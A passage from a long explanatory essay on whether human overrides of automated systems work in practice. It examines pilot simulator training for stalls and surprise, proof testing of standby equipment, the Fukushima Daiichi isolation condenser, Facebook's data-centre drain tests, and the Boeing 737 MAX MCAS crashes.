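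The manual shutdown at Salem on 22 February 1983 met several of these conditions. The operator didn't know that both breakers had stuck, but the falling water level was reason enough to shut the reactor down. The shutdown took one action, and a mistaken shutdown would have done little harm beyond lost electricity.

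## When does simulator training carry over to a real emergency?

Crews rehearse emergency procedures mostly in simulators, where an instructor can simulate an engine failure without endangering anyone. The training is useful only if crews can apply it in a real emergency that comes without warning.

Casner, Geven and Williams tested this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies that airlines regularly train for: a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle; wind shear, a sudden change in the wind; and an engine failure. The pilots faced each one in its usual training form and in a less predictable form.

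*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes 18 pilots who all responded correctly to every emergency presented in its usual form, but often hesitated or made critical errors when the same emergencies took an unfamiliar form.

In routine exercises, pilots often know what is coming. Before a practice stall, the instructor typically asks the pilot to slow the aircraft until the warning sounds, so the pilot already knows what the warning means. A practice engine failure tends to come at the same point in the take-off, and pilots are often told about wind shear in the briefing. They therefore practise choosing and carrying out an action, but get little practice at noticing the problem and working out what it is. Geven said that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in the many forms it can take.

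Even for emergencies that pilots expect, the perfect score of 18 out of 18 rules out only failure probabilities above about 15%.

### The same stall with and without warning

Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether the unexpected events in their experiment really surprised the pilots. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tried to address this gap in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and asked them afterwards how surprised they had been.

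The pilots first learned the FAA's steps for recovering from a stall and practised on eight upsets, repeating the last one until they got it right, which usually took two or three attempts. The researchers told them that the expected stall would happen when they crossed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, the researchers said that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, was beginning. They then asked for a rating on a motion sickness scale beside the throttles, so that the pilots were looking away from their instruments just before the stall. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

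| Recovery step | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Push down enough, and not pull up too early | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

The effect sizes are calculated from the odds that pilots did each step. For pushing the nose down, the odds were 16 to 4 with a warning and 6 to 14 without, a ratio of 9.3. Dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio by 1.81 gives an effect size comparable to a difference of 1.23 standard deviations. The table's count of 11 pilots for the autothrottle step with a warning is probably a small error, since the effect size for that step and the scores of individual pilots both fit 12.

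No pilot completed more steps of the procedure when surprised than when warned, and five completed three fewer. They first responded after 4.1 seconds on average when surprised, compared with 2.0 seconds when warned. Some of that delay must come from looking at the sickness scale. All the pilots still recovered without reaching a critical safety limit.

Many of the pilots also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not train the pilots to full proficiency, and that fully trained pilots might resist surprise better. But in one scenario of another experiment, reported in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

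### Surprise and startle

Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, which the person has to resolve before choosing the right action. Startle is a fast physical and emotional reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slow fuel leak can surprise a pilot without startling them, while a thunderclap in a forecast storm can startle a pilot who expected thunder.

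Landman's pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unexpected stall and 1.4 in the expected one. Their anxiety and heart rate did not differ significantly between the two, which suggests that fear was not the main reason they missed steps. They had prepared for an illusion, and had to drop that explanation before they could remember the stall procedure. One pilot said afterwards that he'd had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch.

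*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. In the experiment, 26 professional pilots each flew eight scenarios while listening to a series of numbers, and had to click once for odd numbers and twice for even. Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but those who reported more surprise did not.

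The clicking task measures how quickly a pilot handles simple information, which a pilot can do well while acting on a wrong idea of what is happening. Several of the scenarios also required no response to the fault. The result is a good reason to treat startle as a separate problem from surprise, but only weak evidence that surprise is harmless. To prepare pilots for both, an airline needs exercises with loud bangs and exercises in which the problem is hard to explain at first.

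### Practice with varied failures

The team that ran the 2017 stall experiment, with one new member, tested a different way of training in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised flying a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type few of them flew regularly, with a failed engine or rudder. Each flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in total.

Ten pilots had predictable practice. The instructor told them which failure was coming and how to respond, and they repeated the same failures several times before moving on. For the other ten, the wind varied, as did the order, timing and side of the failures. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. They got the explanation before the second run.

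The final test combined failures in a way that neither group had practised. The right engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots the remaining controls could not balance the pull of the good engine, so adding power to save a slow approach would roll the aircraft over. Pilots had to land fast, or use little power and come down steeply.

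Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The effect size is about 2.0, by the same conversion as before. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. When their speed fell to 80 knots, the pilots with predictable practice were using 56% of full throttle on average, compared with 19% for those with varied practice (*d* ≈ 1.3).

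A common measure of carry-over compares failures in two groups:

carry-over = (failures in comparison group − failures in trained group) / failures in comparison group

Here the result is (8 − 1) / 8, or about 88%. The comparison group also had training, so this is the gain from varied practice over predictable practice, rather than over no practice. Groups of ten are very small, so with 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 55% after varied practice and as high as 56% after predictable practice.

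Assignment to groups was not completely random. To balance the groups, the researchers moved two instructors and an experienced light-aircraft pilot into the predictable group, which should have helped that group, but it still did worse. A bigger limitation is that the test came shortly after the practice, so nobody knows whether the other group's advantage would last until a pilot's next simulator session.

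The pilots given varied failures took longer to work out what was wrong in some of the practice exercises. An instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went could easily pick the wrong one.

### When training does harm

The carry-over formula gives a negative number when people do worse after training than they would have without it. This can happen when a simulator rewards an action that is wrong in the real system, or when the right action changes and people keep using the old one.

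The recommended way to recover from a stall, for example, has changed. For decades, pilots learned to add power and lose as little height as possible. *Rebuilding Stall Defenses*, an article available from the FAA, explains that specialists now want pilots to move the control column forward at the first sign of a stall, which contradicts that training. Some instructors were still teaching the old technique. Pushing forward can feel wrong when the nose is already low and the aircraft is losing height, and years of practising the old technique could make it harder.

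A simulator exercise may have contributed to a fatal crash in New York in November 2001. After an Airbus A300 flew into another aircraft's wake turbulence, the first officer made a series of large rudder movements that broke off the tail fin, and 265 people died. The NTSB named elements of the airline's upset-recovery training as a contributing factor. In one exercise, the simulator held back the response to the normal roll controls, which could have taught pilots to expect violent rolls and use too much rudder.

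Some training experts also fear that practising recovery from a full stall teaches pilots to wait. Pilots are supposed to react to the first warning, but in these exercises they may have to let several warnings pass. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this with 40 airline pilots.

Half of the pilots had continuous practice, in which they slowed the aircraft themselves and flew past the warnings before recovering. The other half started with the simulator paused at the point where they had to act, and recovered as soon as the simulation resumed. Both groups did 12 exercises. Then a gust caused an unexpected stall while they were changing an autopilot setting.

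Pilots with continuous practice reacted about as quickly as those with paused practice, beginning to push the nose down after an average of 2.4 seconds, compared with 2.5. But continuous practice may have made pilots feel more rushed. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the time pressure at 47 in an announced stall before training and 66 in the surprise stall. The paused group's rating barely changed, from 52 to 53.

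*Negative transfer of training* (2022), the full report of the experiment, suggests a possible hazard in the difference between practice stalls, which pilots bring on at their own pace, and real ones, which they don't. The continuous group also tended to push the nose down less forcefully. This might mean they were hesitant, or that they understood the stall better and could recover more smoothly.

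Continuous practice may have had a benefit too. In a separate test, pilots had to decide whether an aircraft was stalling. Four of the 20 pilots with paused practice mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, and none of those with continuous practice did. This mistake is dangerous because pushing the nose down, as pilots do in a stall, makes the aircraft go even faster.

None of these differences is firm, because the researchers examined many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons. Testing 20 unrelated measures this way gives a 64% chance that at least one will look significant by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰). Pilots who feel rushed also don't necessarily fly badly, and after the training both groups recovered better on nearly every measure. Landman and colleagues recommend both kinds of exercise, so that pilots see how a stall develops and practise reacting when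 one has already begun.

### How realistic the simulator has to be

For training to carry over, a simulator must reproduce the cues that should trigger the override and the forces the person will feel when carrying it out. If a real control takes two hands and the simulated one takes a finger, people will learn the right action but be unprepared to do it. Simulators for the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not accurately reproduce the effort of turning its trim wheel by hand. Some kinds of practice need less realism, and a pilot can rehearse the order of steps on a checklist in front of a photograph of the flight deck.

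Simulators are hard to make realistic in conditions that real aircraft almost never enter. Engineers normally adjust a simulator until it matches measurements from the real aircraft, but they may have few measurements from deep inside a stall. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* concludes that engineers could feasibly build a model from computer calculations, wind tunnel tests and expert opinion instead. The problem became urgent because US airline pilots had to start training for full stalls by early 2019, almost always in simulators.

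People who have experienced the real event can check whether a simulator feels realistic. In a 2013 experiment that Flight Safety Foundation describes, ten test pilots evaluated four simulator models of a stall. Nine had stalled an actual Boeing 737, one of them more than 500 times. Their judgement is good evidence of whether a model feels right, but it cannot show that an airline pilot who trains on it will recover from a real stall.

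Physical sensations can also affect performance. Twelve airline pilots took longer to recover from a stall, lost more height and found the work harder in a centrifuge that reproduced the g-forces of a real recovery than they did without those forces. Ordinary simulators cannot sustain such forces, so good results in them may overstate how well pilots would recover from a real stall. But Flight Safety Foundation warns that adding motion can disorient pilots if the movement they feel does not match what they see.

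### Refreshers and manual docking

Even a realistic simulator session will lose its value if the emergency comes long afterwards. If accuracy keeps fading at the average rate for procedural skills, with half of the training gain lost every 6.5 months, the share of the gain that remains after *t* months is:

remaining gain = 0.5^(*t* / 6.5)

A person would keep about 53% of the gain after six months and 28% after a year. To keep at least 80%, they would need a refresher about every two months. These are rough estimates because skills differ and repeated practice may slow forgetting.

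If people know when they might have to take over, one well-timed refresher can be more useful than several scattered ones. Manual docking of Russian cargo spacecraft is a clear example. The ships normally dock with the International Space Station automatically, but a cosmonaut on the station can steer one by remote control, using a picture from its camera. Cosmonauts seldom need to do this, but the flight plan tells them when a ship will arrive, so they practise on board beforehand and sit at the controls while it approaches. In February 2021 Sergey Ryzhikov took over during the last part of an approach and docked the ship manually.

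An accident on the earlier Mir space station shows what can happen when an operator hasn't practised recently. On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev was steering a cargo ship towards Mir in a test of manual docking. The ship came in too fast and hit the station, puncturing one of its modules. The three people on board had to seal off the module to stop the air escaping.

Tsibliyev had left Earth on 10 February, so any ground training was at least 135 days old. By the formula above, an average person would have kept about 62% of the gain. He had attempted a similar docking in March, but the camera picture failed and the ship missed the station.

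A recent refresher might not have prevented the collision. The approach radar was off for the test, so Tsibliyev had no direct reading of the ship's distance or speed. He had to judge both from the size of the station on his screen, where it was hard to see against the clouds below. A simulator session with the radar working would have prepared him poorly for this, however recent it was.

### Evidence from outside the simulator

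Almost every experiment on carry-over tests people in another simulator session, because it would be unethical to stall an airliner full of passengers to test its crew. Landman, Mol and colleagues call theirs a "quasi-transfer" test for this reason. The results are direct evidence that one kind of practice prepares people for a different simulated event, but the benefit in a real emergency is inferred.

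Simulator studies are most reliable for showing which conditions make pilots perform better or worse. If surprise makes pilots miss steps even when they know they cannot be hurt, they are unlikely to miss fewer in a real emergency. The size of a training benefit is much less certain. Landman, Mol and colleagues think their surprise stall probably caused less surprise and stress than a real one would. Varied practice might help more in a real emergency, where it is harder to recognize the problem, or it might help less, if fear overwhelms people however they have trained.

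Accident records cannot easily show when simulator training carries over to a real emergency, partly because an airline that introduces better training often changes its aircraft and procedures at around the same time. Researchers can also ask pilots about real events. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) did this in a survey about a method for managing startle. Pilots can report whether they used the method and found it helpful, but not how they would have done without it.

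An airline could get better evidence on when simulator training carries over by randomly assigning pilots to different training and then comparing their flight recordings from real unexpected events, including minor ones. Serious failures are so rare that even a large airline might need years to collect enough cases.

### Preparing for failures nobody has foreseen

The main objection to relying on simulators is Bainbridge's point that they cannot reproduce unknown faults. Two reviews for the FAA accept that crews will meet failures they have not trained for: Pruchnicki, Key and Rao's *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events* (2019) and Hancock, Cruit and colleagues' *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022).

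Both reviews respond that crews can learn general problem-solving skills by practising how to gather information, decide what matters most and divide up the work, whatever has failed. Pruchnicki and colleagues cite a study in which crews who did these things got higher ratings when something unexpected happened. They also point to the crew who ditched in the Hudson and the crew who landed the damaged Qantas A380, neither of whom had trained for that exact event.

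These successes show that people can handle some failures nobody taught them to handle, but not that training gave them the ability. The crews were experienced, and good crews may simply be better at both sharing work and flying. Pruchnicki and colleagues concede that researchers still lack a sound way to measure this adaptability, so it is hard to tell whether any course improves it.

The 2018 experiment on varied practice provides a test of the reply. Before the final test with the engine and rudder, both groups faced an unrelated problem in which the displayed airspeed fell increasingly below the real one. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds to identify it and those with predictable practice took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, which they could apply to a new combination of failures.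 There was no clear sign that it improved their problem-solving in general, although with nine usable results in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

A larger experiment, reported in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect Can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016), had a more encouraging result. Half of the 40 airline crews received a briefing and simulator practice on handling startling events. Some crews then had to abandon a landing unexpectedly when they were low on fuel. Others lost their airspeed and altitude data at high altitude and then heard an engine fire bell. The trained crews flew significantly better, although they had not practised these scenarios.

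Some of Gillen's training applied specifically to the scenarios used to test it. The briefing covered the correct pitch and power settings for unusual events, which are the settings a pilot needs without a working airspeed indicator. It also covered the need to watch time and fuel, which mattered in the other scenario. The crews were volunteers who had just finished their regular training, so they were probably in better practice than usual.

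Pilots may also fail to use a general method they have learned. In an experiment by Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019), only 18.4% of pilots applied the startle management method they had been taught, and many thought it did not suit the situation. Pausing to take stock takes attention that people also need for the emergency, and they have to remember the method at the moment when they are least likely to.

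The evidence therefore supports only a limited reply to the objection. Suppose 50% of emergencies closely resemble what people have practised, 30% are new combinations of familiar problems, and 20% are completely unfamiliar. After predictable practice, people might fail in 5% of the first group, 80% of the second and 90% of the third, for an overall failure rate of 44.5%. If varied practice cut failures in the second group to 10%, as it did in the 2018 experiment, and changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall to 23.5%. More than three-quarters of the remaining failures would come from unfamiliar problems.

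## Will the override equipment work after years without use?

A crew can recognise an emergency, choose the right action and still find that the valve does not move. Simulator practice prepares people, but it does not test the real valves, breakers and cables they rely on. If nobody uses that equipment for years, it can break without anyone noticing.

### Faults that stay hidden

A hidden failure is a fault in standby equipment that shows only when someone tests the equipment or needs it. Safety systems can have such faults because they are often passive until a demand occurs, according to course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university. When a pump that runs all day breaks down, the flow stops and somebody notices, but an emergency valve that has seized open looks the same as a healthy one until someone tries to close it. Engineers therefore use proof tests, operating standby equipment at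 planned intervals to reveal hidden failures.

Any part of an override can fail when it is finally needed. At the Salem nuclear plant, a latch stuck inside each breaker. Switch contacts corrode, standby batteries lose their charge, and a telephone link may depend on the same power supply that has just failed.

A software recovery route can stop working because engineers have changed the programs around it, or because it depends on the part that has broken. The website of @Scale, an engineering conference run by Meta, describes an incident of the second kind. A change had stopped the scheduler, the program that starts and stops other programs across a data centre. Engineers would normally have used the scheduler to reverse the change, so they had to restore the scheduler with separate tools that could work without it.

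### How likely the equipment is to have failed

If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that a device has failed by time *t* after its last test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). A demand could come at any moment before the next test, so the useful figure is the average over the whole interval *T*:

average probability of failure = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

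When λ*T* is small, e^(−λ*T*) is close to 1 − λ*T* + (λ*T*)²/2, and the formula simplifies to λ*T*/2. This means that a fault appears, on average, halfway through the interval and goes undetected for the remaining half. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses this short form for equipment that people need no more than once a year, assuming that repairs are quick compared with the time between tests.

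Take a device that develops one hidden failure every 20 years on average, so λ is 0.05 a year:

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure | Probability just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 21% | 39% |
| Never, in 40 years | 57% | 86% (at the end) |

The short form is safe to use only for short intervals, because it would give 25% for tests every ten years and 100% for a device that nobody ever tests. The full formula assumes a constant failure rate, but seals harden and grease dries out, so an old device may fail more often than a new one.

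It is much easier to measure how often equipment fails than how likely a person is to fail. If a company tests 200 similar valves every year for five years and finds 50 that have failed, it has good evidence for a rate of about one failure per valve every 20 years. Simulator tests give weaker evidence about a crew, because the crew expects trouble.

More simulator training does not change the figures in the table, because it affects neither λ nor *T*. Suppose operators fail on 10% of demands and a plant tests the equipment every ten years. The whole override then fails about 29% of the time (1 − 0.90 × 0.79). Training that halved the operators' failures would reduce this to 25%. Testing the equipment every year, with no extra training, would reduce it to 12%. Training can still help people recognise that a device has failed and switch to a backup if there is one.

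These figures also assume that each test reveals every fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a paper from a maker of industrial control systems, calls that unrealistic. If a yearly test reveals only 90% of the faults in the example, the other 10% go unrepaired and accumulate, and the average over 40 years rises from 2.5% to about 11%. Testing every month would barely help, since most of the risk would come from faults the test can't reveal.

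### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

Working equipment can be hard to rely on if nobody knows what it looks like when it is running. Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant in Japan, had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor without pumps. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses, and flows back by gravity. The tank water boils off as steam through vents in the building's wall. Each condenser had four valves. Operators left three open and used the fourth to start or stop the condenser.

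Nobody on the Unit 1 shift had experienced the condensers running before the earthquake of 11 March 2011, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the interim report of Japan's official investigation. They also lacked the training they needed to respond as conditions changed. Some had heard from older colleagues that a working condenser blew steam sideways out of the wall with a roar and bluish flashes.

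Both condensers started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. *Analysis of isolation condenser behavior at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* found that the reactor's pressure then matched what would be expected if the condensers were removing heat as designed. The operators stopped both after 11 minutes because the reactor was cooling faster than the procedures allowed, and then ran one in short bursts.

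At about 15:37, shortly after the tsunami hit, Unit 1 lost its power supplies. The operators had probably just closed the fourth valve. The loss of battery power also triggered a circuit designed to close all four valves if a pipe breaks, to keep radioactive steam from escaping. Some valves closed completely, but those inside the reactor's containment probably stopped partway when their motors lost power.

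The indicator lamps were dead, so the operators had to work out the condenser's state from other clues:

- **The last valve movement.** The operators could not remember whether they had left the fourth valve open or closed, according to the interim report.
- **The design.** Nobody on the shift realised at first that a power failure would close the valves. When investigators later asked many TEPCO staff what such valves do when the power fails, they all thought the valves would close.
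- **The reactor's water level.** A gauge came back briefly at 16:42 and showed the level falling by about 60 cm in 14 minutes, which did not fit with a working condenser.
- **The condenser's tank.** Operators set out to read its water gauge, but turned back at about 17:50 when they met high radiation at the door of the reactor building.
- **The steam.** Nobody thought to look for it until 18:18, and the vents were out of sight from where the operators then stood.

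At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed that two valves were closed. One was the fourth valve. The other should have been open, so the operators suspected that the power failure had closed it. They opened both and saw a little steam above the building, then none. They shut the condenser down again at 18:25 because they feared that the tank was low on water and the pipes might break. They reopened it at about 21:30.

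The plant's emergency centre still believed the condenser had been running. The shift supervisor remembered reporting a problem with it but not saying it was off. The centre therefore made no preparations that day to get water into Unit 1 another way. A diesel pump was available, but it could not push water in until someone lowered the reactor's pressure, and that required batteries the operators did not have. The reactor building exploded the next afternoon.

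TEPCO, the plant's owner, wrote that the operators had no instruments to confirm what the condenser was doing and had to listen and look for steam. That is fair as an account of the control room, but the steam check needed no electricity and was available from the start. However, the steam was easy to misread. When the operators reopened the valve at 21:30, members of the emergency team went outside and saw steam, although the condenser was doing very little. Seven months later its tank was still about 65% full, and nobody had added any water. People who had watched the condenser run at full power could have compared the steam with what they had seen then.

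Later interviews complicate the official account. TEPCO's *『1号機非常用復水器(IC)の操作』に対する回答* (2015), a set of replies to questions about how the condenser was operated, lists five control room staff, four of whom had thought the condenser was not working, hardly working or probably not working. The head of the operations team at the emergency centre had thought it was working, and did not tell the site superintendent otherwise. These recollections date from more than four years later, so they are weaker evidence than notes made that night. But if they are right, the control room staff had largely worked out the condenser's state, and the information did not reach the people who could send help.

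A quicker diagnosis might have saved the reactor, but only if the operators could also have opened the valves. *福島第一原子力発電所事故の対処に係る研究開発* (2012), the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary of its research on the accident, includes a simulation of it. If the condenser had restarted by about 17:06 and kept running, the fuel would have stayed cool. By the time the condenser actually restarted, the fuel was already above 1,000°C. Another analysis suggested that a restart within an hour of the tsunami would have prevented the meltdown, but TEPCO answered that the power failure had made the condenser impossible to control. The inner valves ran on mains power and their handwheels were inside the containment, so the operators had no practical way to open them further.

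An ordinary proof test that morning would not have predicted this failure, because the condensers were still working less than an hour before it. The formula with λ and *T* covers faults that build up while equipment waits, but not faults caused by the same event that creates the demand, such as a flood that cuts off the power. Engineers would have had to cut the battery supply during a planned shutdown and watch the valves close to find this fault.

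American records showed that these valves could close when the condensers were needed. In *Isolation Condenser System Reliability, 1987-1993*, Grant, Poloski and colleagues (1996) studied the five US reactors with isolation condensers. The condensers failed on about 2% of demands if operators' recoveries were counted as successes, and about five times as often if they weren't. The estimate for recoveries is very uncertain because it rests on only one or two opportunities. Every failure to operate happened because the protection system closed the valves when no pipe had broken, whereas risk models had stressed the danger that the starting valve would stick.

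### Ways to exercise the real equipment

The cheapest test is a partial one, which moves one valve or checks one circuit. Grant and colleagues left partial tests out of their estimates because these tests did not exercise the whole system as an accident would. They included a full test, typically done once every five years, that sent steam through the condenser. At that interval, a device that averages one hidden failure every 20 years would be out of order about 12% of the time. Frequent partial tests can lower that figure, but only for the faults they can reveal.

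Scheduled manual operation gives operators practice and tests the equipment. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills, which would also reveal a jammed lever within a day.

Ships must test their steering and its backups on a fixed schedule. Under SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, the crew must test the steering gear within 12 hours before departure, including the auxiliary gear, remote controls and emergency power supply, according to the text published by the Nippon Foundation. National authorities can exempt ships that regularly make short voyages, but these ships must still run the tests at least once a week. At least every three months, crews must also hold an emergency drill in which they steer from the steering gear compartment, practise communicating with the bridge and, where applicable,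 use alternative power supplies. A ship may not enter US waters unless its crew has held such a drill in the previous 48 hours or holds one at least every three months, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

An emergency steering drill tests more of the override than a valve test does, because it also checks whether the person moving the rudder can hear the bridge. Without that, a working rudder is little use. But a logbook entry shows only that a drill took place. To know how reliable emergency steering is, a shipping company would have to divide the number of faults its crews find by the number of drills.

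Large computing services have published better measurements. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes how Facebook moves users' traffic out of a failing data centre and into healthy ones. The company practises this with real traffic several times a week in "drain tests". Every three months it runs a harder "storm test" that cuts a data centre off from the others. Software carries out the steps, but people can stop, skip or override them.

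Before regular testing began, Facebook often lost time in real emergencies because its tools had not kept up with changes to its systems. The first tests of draining a data centre, which means moving its user traffic elsewhere, took more than 10 hours, although they covered only web servers. Engineers kept finding connections between services that they hadn't known about. They later cut the time to drain all user traffic from any data centre to under 40 minutes. In one real emergency, cut cables removed more than 85% of a data centre's connection to the rest of the network, and most user traffic was out in about 17 minutes.

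Facebook's record is unusually good evidence that a company can keep an override working, because it includes more than 100 real incidents as well as tests. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from testing, because Facebook was rewriting the software at the same time. The engineers who built the system also wrote the paper. Still, they found some faults only through tests. In one test, engineers restored web traffic to a data centre before a service that it depended on, and errors continued for more than five hours until they restored that service. When Meta's scheduler stopped, draining traffic, which engineers had practised, kept the outage short for most users while they worked on the less familiar repair.

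### What testing costs

Testing can take the backstop out of service. If each test does so for a time *d*, the equipment is unavailable for a further share *d*/*T* of the time, and the total is roughly:

unavailability ≈ λ*T*/2 + *d*/*T*

An override device is unavailable for the smallest share of time when the interval between tests is *T* = √(2*d*/λ), where *d* is the time the device is offline for each test and λ is the rate of hidden failures. For a device that averages one hidden failure every 20 years and takes eight hours to test, the best interval is about ten weeks, which leaves it unavailable about 1% of the time. Weekly tests would raise that to 4.8%, which is worse than testing once a year. Tests also wear equipment out, and a technician may leave a valve in the wrong position afterwards, which are both reasons to test less often than the formula suggests.

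A test can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent, as the manual docking test at Mir did. In the Nautical Institute's *Check your steering gear*, a mariner describes ships that tested their steering while leaving port, when a failure could have caused a serious incident. One ship's steering did fail, and the ship avoided disaster only because tugs were still attached. Testing at the quay would have been much safer.

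A rough calculation shows how safe a test must be. Suppose the equipment is needed once in 50 years and an accident follows whenever it has failed. For the example device, testing quarterly instead of yearly cuts the failure probability from 2.5% to 0.6%, which prevents about one accident in 2,700 years. The three extra tests a year are worthwhile only if each has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing an equally bad accident.

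Facebook reduced this risk by testing each new service with a little traffic first and slowing down if other data centres began to have problems. Parikh, the company's infrastructure chief, said that "all hell broke loose" in early drills but that users didn't notice, thanks to preparation (AIwire, 2016). Veeraraghavan and colleagues, however, acknowledge that the first drain tests caused problems with the service. The company also had to pay for spare capacity so that the remaining data centres could carry the extra load.

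Even a frequent, safe test may leave out the conditions of a real emergency. A rudder that turns easily in harbour may not turn against heavy seas, and a drain test, which moves traffic out of a data centre, does not show what happens when users' requests are causing the crashes if every data centre is healthy during the test. Moving the traffic would then spread the failure, so Facebook's engineers move a small share first and check the effect before they move the rest.

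## Why did the pilot override fail in the Boeing 737 MAX?

Boeing tested whether pilots could stop a fault in a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX, but its tests left out the other alarms that the same fault would set off. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crews had switches that could stop the function.

### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit higher and farther forward. Near a stall or in a tight turn, they make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow, according to the FAA's (2020) review of the redesigned aircraft. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail, so that the pilot had to pull harder on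 the column.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, rose above a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read far too high, MCAS would push the nose down during an ordinary climb.

At low speed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But using these switches also reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still read high five seconds after the pilot released them. Each movement started from the stabiliser's current position, so a pilot who reversed only half of each full movement would have the stabiliser five degrees out of position after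 four of them.

To stop MCAS permanently, pilots had to follow the runaway stabiliser checklist, which meant holding the column firmly, disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle, moving two cutout switches on the centre stand, and adjusting the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The switches cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which also disabled the pilots' electric trim.

### Three flights with the same fault

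| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor read higher than the right by | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Cutout switches | Used and left off | Not used | Used, then apparently switched back on |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed after about 12 minutes | Crashed after about 6 minutes |

On all three flights, the false reading also made the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's and set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. These alarms began around take-off, before the pilots retracted the flaps and MCAS could act. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how differently the crews then responded.

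The first Lion Air crew countered several MCAS pushes before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain moved the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once, which showed that the electric trim was the source. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot travelling in the flight deck's spare seat had recognised what was happening and told the others what to do.

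After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but not the stick shaker, the stabiliser movement or the use of the cutout switches. The next day's crew therefore took over an aircraft with the same bad sensor, without knowing that the cutout switches had helped the previous crew. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, then retracted them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots countered each push with electric trim, but their final corrections were too small, and they lost control.

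The Ethiopian crew got further. The captain partly countered MCAS's first nose-down push and fully countered the next, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them, which stopped MCAS but left the nose heavy, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, two brief electric trim inputs moved the stabiliser, which suggests that someone had switched the power back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

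The override failed at a different step in each crash. The Lion Air pilots did not realise they had a runaway stabiliser, while the Ethiopian Airlines pilots chose the prescribed action but could not complete it.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. Its hazard assessment relied on these assumptions, among others:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
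- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by trimming.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

The NTSB found that these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and that Boeing used them for all its models. The assumptions led Boeing to classify an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That classification did not require redundant sensors.

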